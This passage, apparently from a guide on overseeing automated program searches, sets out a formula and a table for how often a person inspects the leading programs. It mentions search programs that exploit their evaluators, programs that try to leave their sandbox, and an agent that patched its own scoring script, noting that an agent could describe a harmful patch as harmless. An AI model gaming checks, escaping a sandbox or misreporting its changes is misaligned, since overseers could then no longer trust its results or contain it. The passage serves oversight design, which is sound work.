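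A simple measurement can sometimes give early warning. Before training, the model in *Kevin* always began its reasoning with "Okay,". During a long training run it began to use odd variations such as "Okay Amigos", and about 15 steps later it started producing nonsense. In a program search, the experimenter can track the programs' length, running time and the words in their comments.

### Choosing the next interval

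A rough calculation shows how much longer the next interval can be. Suppose a person inspects the leading programs after every *T* candidates, and each inspection costs as much as scoring *C* candidates. Exploits that escape the automatic checks and mislead the search appear at a rate of λ per candidate. An exploit appears on average halfway through an interval, so the search wastes about *T*/2 candidates before the next inspection finds it. The cost per candidate of inspections and wasted work is then about

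*C*/*T* + λ*T*/2,

which is smallest when *T* = √(2*C*/λ).

If an inspection uses as many resources as 20 candidates and such an exploit appears once in 1,000 candidates, the best interval between inspections is 200 candidates. If the exploit appears once in 10,000, the best interval is about 630, so an exploit that is ten times rarer justifies an interval only about three times as long.

The experimenter has to estimate λ from earlier runs. If 300 candidates have produced no such exploit, the 95% upper bound on the rate is still 1 in 100, which gives an interval of about 60.

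The formula assumes that exploits are rare within one interval, that inspections find them, and that the search can restart from a copy saved just before the exploit. It also assumes a constant rate of exploits, although the KernelBench results suggest that the problem grows during a run. It counts only wasted computing, so it can't justify long intervals for a program that could do damage outside the sandbox.

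The changes in the table are rules of thumb.

| Finding at an inspection | Next interval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and held-out scores rose together, and a person understands the leading programs | up to three times as long | the gains appear to be real |
| Nobody can explain the leading program | unchanged until someone has simplified it | an exploit could be hidden in it |
| The visible score has stopped rising or is near a known limit | half as long | few honest improvements may be left |
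| The held-out score is falling further behind | half as long, after finding the cause | overfitting or an exploit is likely |
| Programs are growing, slowing down or changing style | half as long | the search may be drifting |
| The person finds a new kind of exploit | pilot length, after a repair | the repaired score is untested |
| The model, prompt, evaluator or hardware has changed | pilot length | earlier inspections may no longer apply |

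Some events should bring in a person regardless of the interval. If a program tries to get out of its sandbox, an automatic halt can stop the job, but a person should decide whether to restart it. A person should also step in when a detector or alarm fails, because the interval was chosen on the assumption that they work.

A person should also approve every change to the evaluator, including helpful ones. When an AIDE² agent repaired a faulty scoring script, it described the patch as narrow and low-risk. That appears to have been accurate, but an agent could describe a harmful patch the same way.

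Finally, a person should examine a winning program before anyone uses it outside the search or lets it direct another search. If a program that directs a search has an unnoticed fault, every program it writes may inherit it. Srikanth and colleagues let an evolved agent propose rewrites in place of the engineers' agent. After 50 steps, the average grades over three runs with each agent were 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show which agent was better.
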